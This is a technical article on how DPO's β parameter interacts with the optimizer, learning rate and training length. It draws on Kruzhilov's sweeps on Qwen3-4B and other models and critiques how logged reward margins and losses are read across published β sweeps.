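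Gradient clipping can reduce the prefactor's effect on update size. Many training setups cap the gradient's length, often at 1. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the early gradient had a length of about 0.33 at β = 0.0025 and about 9 at β = 0.075. A cap of 1 would leave the first unchanged and shorten the second to 1, removing most of the difference between them.

### Adam and RMSprop

Developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain SGD. The usual choice is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which adds weight decay. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and changes the parameter by

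−η m / (√v + ε).

Adam divides by √v, which gives a parameter with consistently small gradients roughly the same step as one with large gradients. The stabilizer ε, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, prevents division by zero. Adam's decay rates, often written β₁ and β₂, are unrelated to DPO's β.

Write the gradient of the DPO loss as βh, where h holds everything except the prefactor. Then m is β times the running average of h, and √v is β times the corresponding root for h. Dividing numerator and denominator by β gives

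−η m_h / (√v_h + ε/β).

The prefactor has cancelled, and the only trace of it is in ε/β. Kruzhilov defines a threshold at which the two terms in the denominator are equal,

β_crit = ε / √v_h.

At the threshold, the step is half its full size, and at nine times the threshold, it is 90 percent of full size. Far below the threshold, ε/β dominates and the step becomes proportional to β, as it is under SGD.

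| Optimizer | Initial step in Δ scales with | Initial step in u scales with |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ηβ | ηβ² |
| Adam, β well above β_crit | η | ηβ |
| Adam, β well below β_crit | ηβ/ε | ηβ²/ε |

Kruzhilov uses logged gradient lengths and the number of trainable parameters to estimate β_crit at the start of training. The estimates are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. β_crit falls as gradients grow during training, reaching 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ for Mamba-2. Even with the largest of these estimates, the stabilizer shortens the step by only about 0.1 percent at β = 0.01 and 0.01 percent at β = 0.1. The policy therefore moves almost the same amount early in an Adam run at every commonly used β.

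The same holds for RMSprop, which also divides by a running root-mean-square of the gradient. *Direct Preference Optimization* used RMSprop in its experiments and kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ for summarization, where it raised β from 0.1 to 0.5. The larger β should have left the length of the first steps nearly the same, whereas under SGD it would have made them five times as long.

Adam cancels only the scale factor that all pairs share. The relative weights of pairs within a batch still depend on β through the sigmoid, so runs with different β produce increasingly different policies once the gaps are large enough. A pair's weight falls to half its initial value at a margin of about 1.1, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 nats at β = 0.5, 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. If a short run ends with typical gaps of 10 nats, β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 will produce nearly the same policy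 under Adam, although their nominal KL weights differ by a factor of ten.

Kruzhilov also tested AdamW at extremely small β, training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, with five random seeds per setting. The model learned clearly at β = 0.001, but at 10⁻⁶ and below the KL divergence stayed close to zero. The formula predicts the direction of this effect, but the effect is larger than the estimated threshold implies. With β_crit at 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, steps at β = 10⁻⁶ should begin at about 60 percent of full size and approach full size later, which would slow the policy but not hold it at the reference. One possible reason is that the estimate uses the root-mean-square gradient over all parameters. In the UltraFeedback runs, this was about four times the mean absolute gradient, so a few large gradients dominate it and most parameters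 have higher thresholds.

### A model of where training stops

With unanimous labels, the final gap depends on where training stops. Kruzhilov models this with a tolerance τ: a pair stops moving once its gradient with respect to Δ falls below τ. The tolerance stands for batch noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps, all lumped together. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and therefore

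Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

The formula applies only when β is greater than 2τ, because the gradient is largest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β/2 is below the tolerance, the policy never leaves the reference. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, Δ* rises steeply, reaching its maximum of 0.278/τ at β ≈ 4.6τ. Beyond that, Δ* declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β, because the logarithm grows more slowly than the β that divides it.

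With τ = 0.0006, for example, the gap does not grow at all when β is below 0.0012. It peaks at about 464 nats near β = 0.0028 and falls to about 51 nats at β = 0.1. The common reading of β, that a larger value gives a smaller gap, holds only for values of β above the peak.

The location of the peak depends on the learning rate, so the preference data alone do not determine it. Kruzhilov relates τ to a noise level divided by ηg², so doubling the learning rate η should halve both τ and the β at which the peak occurs. If a developer lowers the learning rate tenfold, a β that was well past the peak could now be at the peak or in the dead zone.

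### The HelpSteer3 sweep

The main evidence for this model is Kruzhilov's sweep of β on HelpSteer3 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with 33 million parameters. Each run trained for six epochs on about 36,000 pairs, using SGD with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 24 pairs. The sweep covered fourteen values of β from 0.0005 to 0.3. Most values were run with two to five seeds, and the two largest with one.

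Kruzhilov measured the realized KL by sampling eight responses from the trained policy for each of 256 held-out prompts and averaging the log-ratio per token. The results come from the epoch in which the policy best separated the held-out pairs, as measured by a loss that omits the run's β. The last column shows Δ* for τ = 0.000637, the value that fits the sweep best.

| β | KL per token (nats) | Mean gap on held-out pairs (nats) | Δ* (nats) |
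|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 202 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 385 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 171 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

A KL of 1.00 nat per token is a large shift, because the log-ratio adds up to 300 nats over a 300-token response. The KL at β = 0.003 was nearly the same as at 0.0025, so the peak lies near these two values. The KL drops steeply on either side of the peak. The runs at β = 0.0005 and β = 0.3 both stayed within a few hundredths of a nat per token of the reference, even though their β values differ by a factor of 600.

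The common reading predicts the decline to the right of the peak, but the results on the left contradict that reading. It implies that the run at 0.0005 should have ended furthest from the reference, but that run hardly moved. The differences between neighboring settings on the left are many times the spread between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The sweep is stronger evidence for the peak than for the stopping model. Kruzhilov estimated τ twice, from the location of the peak and from the shape of the whole curve, and got 0.00060 and 0.00064. Both estimates come from the runs the model is meant to explain, and he describes their agreement as only a check of internal consistency. The fit also uses a free vertical scale, because the observed mean gap is far below Δ*, which describes a single idealized pair. If the model had the right shape, the observed gap would be a constant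 fraction of Δ*, but the fraction is 0.35 at the peak, 0.27 at β = 0.02 and 0.59 at β = 0.3. The model therefore matches the curve only to within a factor of about two.

The model is also inaccurate in the dead zone. It predicts no movement at β = 0.001, but the mean gap reached 28 nats, about the same as at β = 0.04. A simpler explanation fits the two smallest settings better. If the run ends before the policy has moved far, the gap should be the initial step times the amount of training. With the measured value of g at the start (about 250) and a learning rate that sums to 0.91 over the run, this gives 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001, compared with measured gaps of 16 and 28.

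A limited number of steps can even produce a peak without any tolerance. Kruzhilov integrates the step formula over a whole run, holding g constant, and obtains

Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = g²βH,

where H is the sum of the learning rates. Solving this for Δ at each β gives a curve that rises in proportion to β, peaks where βΔ = 2 and then declines. With the same measured inputs, the peak comes at a gap of 164 nats, close to the observed 152, but at β ≈ 0.012, about four times too high. The equation also overshoots the observed gaps at larger β. Holding g constant is one source of error, since g rose to around 360 during the first epoch. Another is that both models treat labels as unanimous, while real labelers disagree, and disagreement on similar pairs gives the gap a finite target that shrinks as β grows.

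The sweep shows that under SGD, at one learning rate and one length of training, the distance from the reference first rises and then falls as β increases. It is unclear whether the small-β runs stop because they are below the noise level or because they run out of steps. A developer could find out by training longer, since only runs that were short of steps would keep moving.

Runs with small β can also catch up late in training. Kruzhilov trained Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF using SGD and a learning rate five times as high. At the smaller β values, gradients surged after a slow start because the gap became more sensitive to the parameters as the policy moved. The run at β = 0.001 ended up separating held-out pairs better than the run at 0.01.

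These results come from a single-author preprint of August 2026, which used models of at most 4 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA. Using SGD also makes the effect far more visible than in ordinary practice. Kruzhilov notes that AdamW compensates for the prefactor effectively at β between 0.01 and 0.2, which is why most developers never notice it. Even with SGD, every setting from 0.01 upward in this sweep lies past the peak, where the usual rule about β holds. The sweep is best read as showing that the prefactor can reverse the effect of β under conditions that most published DPO runs avoid.

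### Searching over beta and the learning rate

β and the learning rate η both affect step size, so a sweep over β at one learning rate doesn't show whether the best β would be the same at another. Varying both is therefore more informative than testing more values of β alone.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a sweep over β for Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. Performance on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, generally improved as β decreased, up to a point. The paper treats β as the strength of the KL constraint and attributes the pattern to that constraint. Benchmark scores can't show whether this explanation is correct, because quality may drop at very small β either when the policy has moved too far from the reference model or when weak updates have left it undertrained.

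*Pre-DPO* (2025) comes closer to a joint search. For DPO, it first tries seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷. It then tries the two best values at four other learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. This takes 15 runs instead of the 35 needed to test every combination. However, it can miss a β that does badly at 6 × 10⁻⁷ but would do well at another learning rate.

Under plain SGD that would be a serious bias, because the initial step at β = 0.005 is 200 times smaller than at β = 1, and the learning rates in the second stage are all less than twice the rate used in the first. With Adam the initial steps are nearly equal, so the two-stage search loses less. It can still miss a good combination of β and learning rate, because the learning rate also determines how soon the gaps grow large enough for the sigmoid to noticeably affect the updates. A full grid that recorded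 the realized KL under both optimizers would separate these effects. It could also test the stopping model on runs not used to fit it, by checking whether the peak under SGD moves to half the β when the learning rate doubles.

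## Comparing losses and reward margins between runs with different beta

Few developers measure the KL divergence when they sweep over β. They usually compare runs by the metrics that the training software logs, several of which depend on β. Within one run β is constant, so a rising reward margin means that the log-ratio gap is widening, but runs with different β can have the same margin and very different gaps.

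### What a DPO trainer logs

Hugging Face defines each metric that its trainer records. Written in terms of the gap Δ, the main ones are as follows.

| Logged quantity | Definition | β in the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of −log σ(βΔ) | Yes |
| Chosen reward | Average of β times the chosen response's log-ratio | Yes |
| Rejected reward | Average of β times the rejected response's log-ratio | Yes |
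| Reward margin | Average of βΔ | Yes |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with Δ above zero | No |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Averages under the policy alone | No |
| Gradient norm | Length of the loss gradient before clipping | Yes |

Another version of the metric list in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the two rewards as log-probability differences "scaled by beta", though the metric names don't indicate this scaling. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to Thinking Machines' training software, lists the same loss, accuracy, margin and reward metrics.

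The quantities without β in their formula still vary over a sweep, because β affects which policy training produces. But if two runs with different β ended with the same policy, these quantities would be equal, while those with β in their formula would differ.

Suppose that runs at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 both end with a gap of 2 nats on some pair. The first run logs a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598, and the second logs a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313. The second run seems to have learned much more, although the gap is the same. If the gap is −2 nats instead, so that both policies have moved in the wrong direction, the losses are 0.798 and 1.313, and the run with the smaller β looks better.

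Real datasets contain pairs with positive gaps and pairs with negative gaps. Take a policy with a gap of 5 nats on three pairs and −5 nats on a fourth. Its average loss is 0.599 at β = 0.1 and 0.704 at β = 0.5, which is worse than the loss of 0.693 before training. The lowest loss, 0.562, occurs at β ≈ 0.22, where the predicted preference probability on the pairs with positive gaps is 75 percent, equal to the share of pairs with positive gaps. So for a fixed policy, changing β in the loss only changes how well the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

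Hinge and IPO losses also can't be compared directly between runs with different β. With the hinge loss in Hugging Face's trainer, β is the reciprocal of the target gap, so the loss on a pair reaches zero at a gap of 10 nats for β = 0.1 and 2 nats for β = 0.5. PyTorch offers the same loss but calls the parameter gamma. Under IPO, whose loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², even the starting loss differs, at 25 for β = 0.1 and 1 for β = 0.5.

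The DPO gradient is multiplied by β, so gradient norms need to be divided by β before runs are compared. Even then, the sigmoid factor in the gradient still depends on β once training is under way. Different trainers may also log different quantities under similar names. Kruzhilov notes that his code recorded the mean absolute gradient per parameter, even where his plots label it a norm, while Hugging Face's trainer records the Euclidean norm. For his Qwen3-4B runs on HelpSteer3, which trained 33 million parameters, the Euclidean norm is roughly 16,000 to 18,000 times the mean absolute gradient.

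### Reward margins against measured KL

The HelpSteer3 sweep shows that the logged margin can be a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. Kruzhilov reports the mean gap on held-out pairs and the KL divergence, but not the margin, so the third column below gives the margin as β times each mean gap.

| β | Mean gap (nats) | Reward margin (β × mean gap) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
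| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 28.1 | 0.028 | 0.353 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.540 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 1.18 | 0.130 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 2.98 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 0.010 |

The reward margin rises with every increase in β, including the six settings left out of the table. KL rises until β = 0.0025 and then falls. From β = 0.0025 to β = 0.3, the margin grows almost tenfold while KL drops by a factor of a hundred. A developer who picked the run with the largest reward margin would therefore get the policy closest to the reference.

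The runs at β = 0.0005 and β = 0.2 have similar mean gaps, but their margins differ by a factor of about 370. The loss is just as misleading at small β. A margin of 0.008 lowers the loss by only about 0.004, from 0.693 to 0.689, so the run at β = 0.0005 would look as if training had not changed the model, even though its KL is about twice that of the run at β = 0.2.

The distribution of gaps also differs between these two policies, even though their mean gaps are similar. At β = 0.0005 the median gap is 10 nats and the 95th percentile is 112. At β = 0.2 the median is 14 and the 95th percentile is 40. The sigmoid probably explains the shorter tail at β = 0.2, because a pair with a gap of 40 nats has almost no weight left in the gradient there. At β = 0.0005, a pair with a gap of 112 nats still has nearly its full weight.

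The margins in the table vary more than 400-fold. They would all be equal if every run had used a flexible policy and reached the best fit to the labels. The margin changes more slowly in the middle of the sweep, from 0.60 at β = 0.005 to 0.91 at β = 0.02, but it doesn't level off.

SGD makes the spread in this sweep larger than it would be under Adam, because it slows the runs at small β. But comparing runs by their loss can be misleading under Adam too. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with Adam, using a DPO loss rescaled to remove the prefactor β from the gradient, then evaluated the ordinary DPO loss on held-out pairs. This loss was lowest for the run at β = 0.015, which had learned least. At β = 0 it was exactly log 2 throughout, because β multiplies every gap by zero. When he evaluated all runs with the same β, the order reversed, and the runs at β = 0 and 0.002 came out best.

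### Runs with equal losses and different policies

The loss depends on β and the gap Δ only through their product, so a small β with a large gap can give the same loss as a large β with a small gap. Kruzhilov gives the example of a gap of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.02. Both have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313.

To see whether this happens in training, he ran pairs of experiments with the learning rate η proportional to 1/β. The best-replicated pair trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback using SGD for six epochs, with four random seeds per setting. One setting had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, and the other had β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

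| Epoch | Validation loss, β = 0.01 | Validation loss, β = 0.02 | KL per token, β = 0.01 | KL per token, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5727 | 0.5662 | 0.466 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.5539 | 0.5520 | 0.484 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.5257 | 0.5307 | 0.639 | 0.203 |
| 6 | 0.5210 | 0.5219 | 0.814 | 0.278 |

From the end of the first epoch, the validation losses stay within about 0.005 nats of each other, while the KL at β = 0.01 is 2.9 to 4.1 times the KL at β = 0.02. If every pair had the final average loss, the reward margin would be about 0.38, or a log-ratio gap of 38 nats at β = 0.01 and 19 nats at β = 0.02. The KL ratio is plausible because, for small departures from the reference, KL grows roughly with the square of the log-ratios, so gaps twice as large would go with about four times the KL.

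The models also behaved differently. On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge and GPT-4-turbo's answers as the opponent, the length-controlled win rate was 48.6 percent at β = 0.01 and 62.4 percent at β = 0.02. This win rate corrects for a judge's preference for long answers. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed its instructions, the score was 78.2 percent of prompts at β = 0.01 and 79.8 percent at β = 0.02.

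The AlpacaEval difference is many times the variation between seeds, so the loss curves didn't show an important difference between the runs. The cause is less clear because β and the learning rate both differed. The comparison also includes no score for the model before training, so it doesn't show whether the run at β = 0.01 lost quality or only gained less.

### Why the losses coincide

With g again the length of the gap's gradient, an SGD step changes the margin u by

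ηβ² σ(−u) g².

If g stays constant, two runs with the same ηβ² have the same margin and loss at every step. This also holds for training in batches if the gradients of the gaps do not change. Matching a run after doubling β would therefore require a quarter of its learning rate, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the UltraFeedback experiment.

Kruzhilov halved the learning rate instead, which keeps ηβ constant. The gap therefore starts growing at the same speed in both runs, but the margin starts growing twice as fast at β = 0.02. Consistent with this, the run at β = 0.02 has the lower validation loss halfway through the first epoch, 0.5662 against 0.5727. After that, its sigmoid weights fall sooner, so it slows down and the other run catches up.

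In Kruzhilov's account, both runs stall at the same margin because the step size in his stopping model depends on β and the learning rate η only through ηβ and u. Disagreement among the labels could also explain the result without any stalling. The best-fitting margins are the same at every β, so two runs that approach the best fit also approach the same loss. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict equal losses late in training and larger gaps at the smaller β.

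The rule is different for Adam, whose initial step in the margin is proportional to ηβ at common values of β. Halving the learning rate when β doubles should give matching losses from the start. All of Kruzhilov's paired runs used SGD, so this remains a prediction from the update rule. If it is right, a joint search over β and the learning rate with Adam will contain many sets of runs with almost identical loss curves but gaps proportional to 1/β.

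### Three weaker comparisons

Kruzhilov repeated the experiment on three other combinations of data and model, using one seed for each and again holding ηβ constant. The table gives the results after six epochs, with the smaller β first.

| Dataset and model | β | Validation loss | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.5826 and 0.5847 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
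| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.6624 and 0.6591 | 0.721 and 0.116 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.6607 and 0.6593 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

On HelpSteer3 the losses never differ by more than 0.003 nats, but the KL ratio is about ten. The exact ratio isn't very reliable, because the run at β = 0.1 stayed so close to the reference that sampling error noticeably affects its KL estimate. After the first epoch that estimate was −0.003, although a true KL divergence can't be negative.

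With Ministral-3B the losses stay within 0.009 nats of each other and the KL ratio is between 6 and 8. But these runs had barely reduced the loss from its starting value of 0.693. After two epochs the run at β = 0.01 had lowered it by 0.019 and the run at β = 0.03 by 0.027, so the difference of 0.008 is a large share of either reduction. By the sixth epoch the reductions were closer, at 0.031 and 0.034.

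The match is poorest on HH-RLHF. After one epoch the validation losses were 0.642 at β = 0.005 and 0.671 at β = 0.015, and the final training losses were 0.62 and 0.53, respectively. Kruzhilov attributes this to noisy data, large movements away from the reference and an early difference between the runs that had not closed after six epochs. The last explanation does not fit his numbers well, because his model predicts that the run with the larger β will be ahead early on, but the run with the smaller β had the lower validation loss for the first five epochs.

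Its loss then rose from 0.634 after the second epoch to 0.661 after the sixth, while its KL reached 4 nats per token. The final losses were therefore nearly equal because the two curves were crossing, not converging. A likely cause is overfitting in the run with the smaller β, which also had three times the learning rate.

In these experiments, runs reached the same final loss in different ways, and their KL always differed by a factor of about three or more.

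### Quantities that can be compared

The gap is the easiest quantity to recover. Dividing the logged reward margin by β gives the mean gap exactly, because β multiplies every pair's gap by the same number. However, a long tail can pull the mean well above the typical gap. At the peak of the HelpSteer3 sweep, the mean gap was 152 nats, the median 87 and the 95th percentile 708, so a modest share of pairs accounted for much of the mean. Reporting the median as well takes almost no extra work if the trainer saves each pair's gap.

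Developers can compare losses between runs if they evaluate every run with the same β, whatever β it used in training. They can't calculate the loss at that shared β from the logged average loss, because the loss isn't linear in the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. They need the values for individual pairs.

Kruzhilov evaluates every run with β = 1 and no reference model. The loss on a pair is then −log σ(z), where z is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. On HelpSteer3 this loss falls from 13.93 at a training β of 0.0005 to 9.92 at 0.0025, then rises to 13.80 by 0.3, mirroring the rise and fall of the gap. The loss is this high because log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by tens of nats. At that scale, −log σ(z) is close to zero for a correctly ordered pair and close to −z for a misordered one. The average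 loss is therefore roughly the average number of nats by which the policy favors rejected responses, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. It changes little when the gap grows on pairs that the policy already orders correctly.

The choice of the common β can also change which run has the lower loss. The policy with gaps of 5, 5, 5 and −5 nats has a loss of 0.599 at β = 0.1 and 0.704 at β = 0.5. Another policy, with gaps of 2, 2, 2 and −1 nats, has losses of 0.635 and 0.478. The first policy has the lower loss at β = 0.1 and the second at β = 0.5, because a larger β penalizes the first policy's badly misordered pair more heavily. Evaluating at two or three values of β shows whether the ranking depends on the choice.

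Reward accuracy needs no conversion, but it ignores the size of the gaps. Both of these policies score 75 percent, and a run that moves every gap by a hundredth of a nat in the right direction scores 100 percent. Reward accuracy is also relative to the reference, so a pair counts as correct when the policy has moved toward the chosen response, even if it still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues' study of how DPO models rank responses used the stricter test of whether the chosen response is more probable. Published accuracies are comparable only if they use the same test.

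Of these quantities, only measured KL describes the policy's own outputs, and Hugging Face doesn't list it among the metrics for its trainer. The logged chosen reward divided by β can't substitute for it, because that value averages log-ratios over stored responses instead of samples from the policy. It can even be negative after the policy has moved far from the reference model, if the chosen responses have become less likely.

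Estimating KL requires generating text. Kruzhilov sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts, which was enough to distinguish 0.8 nats per token from 0.3 but not to resolve differences of a few thousandths. He records KL both per token and per response, because policies with the same KL per token can differ in KL per response. At 0.1 nats per token, a policy that writes 200 tokens per response is 20 nats from the reference, and one that writes 400 is 40 nats away. The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO applies to whole responses, so a sweep in which response length changes with β needs KL per response as well as per token.

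## What a beta sweep varies, and how published sweeps have been read

Guides and papers on DPO disagree about what raising β does. Thinking Machines recommends starting at 0.1 and calls higher values "more conservative". *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that larger values enforce stronger updates and that smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference. A developer who wants a cautious run would therefore raise β under the first description and lower it under the second. Researchers have also used one description or the other to explain their β sweeps, often without measuring how far the policy moved.

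### Conflicting descriptions of beta

PyTorch's documentation for the loss function *DPOLoss* calls β a temperature parameter, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, but doesn't say what raising it does. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, treats a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure" and says that in common derivations β is inversely related to the pull toward the reference. Some papers do define β that way, but in DPO a larger β means a stronger pull toward the reference.

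Most of these descriptions are right about one role of β under some conditions.

| Claim about a larger β | Role of β | When the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the policy closer to the reference | KL weight | Training gets near the best fit, or gaps grow until the sigmoid slows them |
| It sharpens the predicted preferences | Inverse temperature | Always, for a fixed policy with nonzero gaps |
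| It strengthens the updates | Multiplier on the gradient | Under SGD, while margins are below about 1.28 |

The last claim usually fails for a sweep with Adam, because Adam removes a multiplier that all pairs share. It can still hold within a single run if β differs between pairs. He et al. give every pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3. At the start, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient of a pair with β = 0.03, and Adam preserves that ratio because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

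Later in training, once both pairs' gaps exceed about 10 nats, the ratio reverses and the pair with the smaller β has the larger gradient. If 80 percent of labelers agree on each pair, the best-fitting gap is 4.6 nats at β = 0.3 and 46 nats at β = 0.03. A small β therefore keeps a pair near the reference only if training ends early. Similarly, the runs with very small β in Kruzhilov's SGD sweep stayed near the reference because their updates were weak.

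In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) warns that a high β amplifies updates and causes the policy to drift from the reference. But the method raises β when a running average of the KL divergence exceeds its target, which makes sense only if a higher β reduces drift.

The margins determine which of these happens. Chai's runs lasted only 120 steps with four pairs per step, so many margins may never have passed 1.28. Chai reports win rates but no KL values, so the results don't show which direction β moved the policy.

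### Thirteen values of beta on three models

Pollanen ran an unusually dense sweep, with 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and trained for 200 steps of four pairs each, using AdamW, LoRA and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Pollanen scored the models on 14 short test questions. A positive score means the model gives the correct answer a higher log-probability per token than the wrong one.

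The main finding is that Mistral-7B's average score on three logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen also reports that a model's preference margin is a poor guide to its abilities. Over the 13 LLaMA-2 runs, the margin and the logic score correlated at −0.91. Pollanen interprets this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure damages what the measure was meant to track.

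That interpretation depends on whether the margin contains β. Pollanen calls the margin "the optimized proxy" but gives no formula. The table shows some of the Mistral-7B results, with the gap each margin implies if it contains β.

| β | Reported margin | Implied gap (nats) | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | −0.40 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3,100 | −0.65 |
| 0.004 | 5.8 | 1,450 | −0.33 |
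| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 | +0.16 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 530 | +0.04 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 250 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | −0.38 |

AdamW's update rule gives some indirect evidence that the margin contains β. If it did not, the margin would be the gap Δ itself, which would run from 1.4 to 8.3 nats. In the 11 runs with β up to 0.02, βΔ would then never exceed 0.1, and the sigmoid weight of a typical pair would stay between 0.475 and 0.5. The gradients would differ almost only by the factor β, which AdamW cancels. Because these runs also used the same random seed, they should have ended with nearly the same margin, but their margins differ by a factor of five.

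If the margin contains β, the two smallest settings have similar gaps, and the gaps then shrink as the sigmoid takes effect at larger β. This fits AdamW better. But a gap of 2,800 nats is very large, more than 9 nats per token for a 300-token response. The run at β = 0.0005 also scored 4.44 on questions about output format, while the run at 0.001 scored −0.62, which is odd for two policies with similar gaps. Scores for the untrained Mistral-7B would show whether training at β = 0.0005 changed the model at all.

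The answer matters because dividing the margins by β reverses the sign of all three correlations that Pollanen reports for Mistral-7B. The correlation with the logic score changes from +0.27 to −0.61, with format from −0.70 to +0.65, and with negation questions from −0.64 to +0.58. The +0.65 for format depends heavily on the run at β = 0.0005. The LLaMA-2 correlation might also change sign, depending on that model's margins at each β. Pollanen's advice not to choose β by the margin is sound with or without this division.

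The band of positive logic scores is also less certain than the dense sweep suggests. At β = 0.01, the three logic questions scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the average is positive only because of the second question. Pollanen warns that scores near the band vary between seeds. At β = 0.006, five seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.13, almost as large as the highest score in the band. In a separate experiment, five seeds at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29. That supports a positive score at 0.01, but single runs can't locate the edges of the band.

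The same experiment tested whether the effects of a high β persist. One set of runs trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. A second set trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more, and its average logic score was −0.12. Pollanen attributes the drop to the earlier, higher β. However, the second set also trained for twice as long, and the extra 200 steps might have lowered the score at any β. Runs trained at β = 0.01 for all 400 steps would separate the two causes.

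Pollanen suggests a mechanism in which a KL term and a preference term become similar in size near β = 0.01, and the KL term dominates at higher β. But the DPO loss has no separate KL term, so there is no separate KL gradient to track. The suggested mechanism also implies that a higher β restrains the policy, although elsewhere in the paper a higher β means more pressure on it.

### When beta and training length change together

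*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) applies DPO to a small network that looks up insurance rules. Prior authorization is an insurer's advance approval of a medical procedure. For each simulated request, the network retrieves sections of policy text one at a time and decides when to stop. A fixed program then decides the request from the retrieved sections, and accuracy is the share of 200 test requests that it decides correctly.

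| β | Epochs | Accuracy | Average retrieval steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 79.5% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 85.5% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 10.6 |

Sharifullin and colleagues conclude that a higher β improves accuracy because it strengthens the KL constraint and keeps the policy near its reference, a network trained to imitate logged decisions. But the run with the highest β also trained for four times as many epochs as the run with the lowest. Either the higher β or the longer training could have caused the difference in accuracy of 12.5 percentage points, which is too large to be sampling error.

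Other results in the paper give mixed evidence on whether the β = 3 policy stayed close to its reference. An imitation-only network also reached 92.0 percent, so a policy that stays close to its reference could be expected to do well. The final loss at β = 3 was 0.35, which would mean a gap of only 0.29 nats if every pair had that loss. But the imitation network used all 20 allowed steps on every request, while the DPO policy at β = 3, the highest value, used the fewest of the three. That policy is therefore the least like the imitation network in how much it retrieves.

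β is also not strictly a KL weight here, because the derivation of DPO requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Sharifullin and colleagues compare single retrieval steps from a better and a worse attempt. After the first step, the two attempts have usually retrieved different sections, so the network faces different situations.

Since the network has only about 265,000 parameters, a fuller experiment would take little compute. Training the network for 2,000 epochs at each of the three values of β, and testing it after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, would show how much of the improvement comes from β.

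### The same values of beta on two kinds of pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, kept training at one epoch and varied the data instead. One dataset was Anthropic's HH collection of about 170,000 dialogues, in which people chose between two responses of often similar quality. For the other, they kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with text from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, whose responses were much weaker. The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen response, as reprinted by Fan and colleagues.

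| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality (original HH) | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Clearly different quality | 7% | 28% | 31% |

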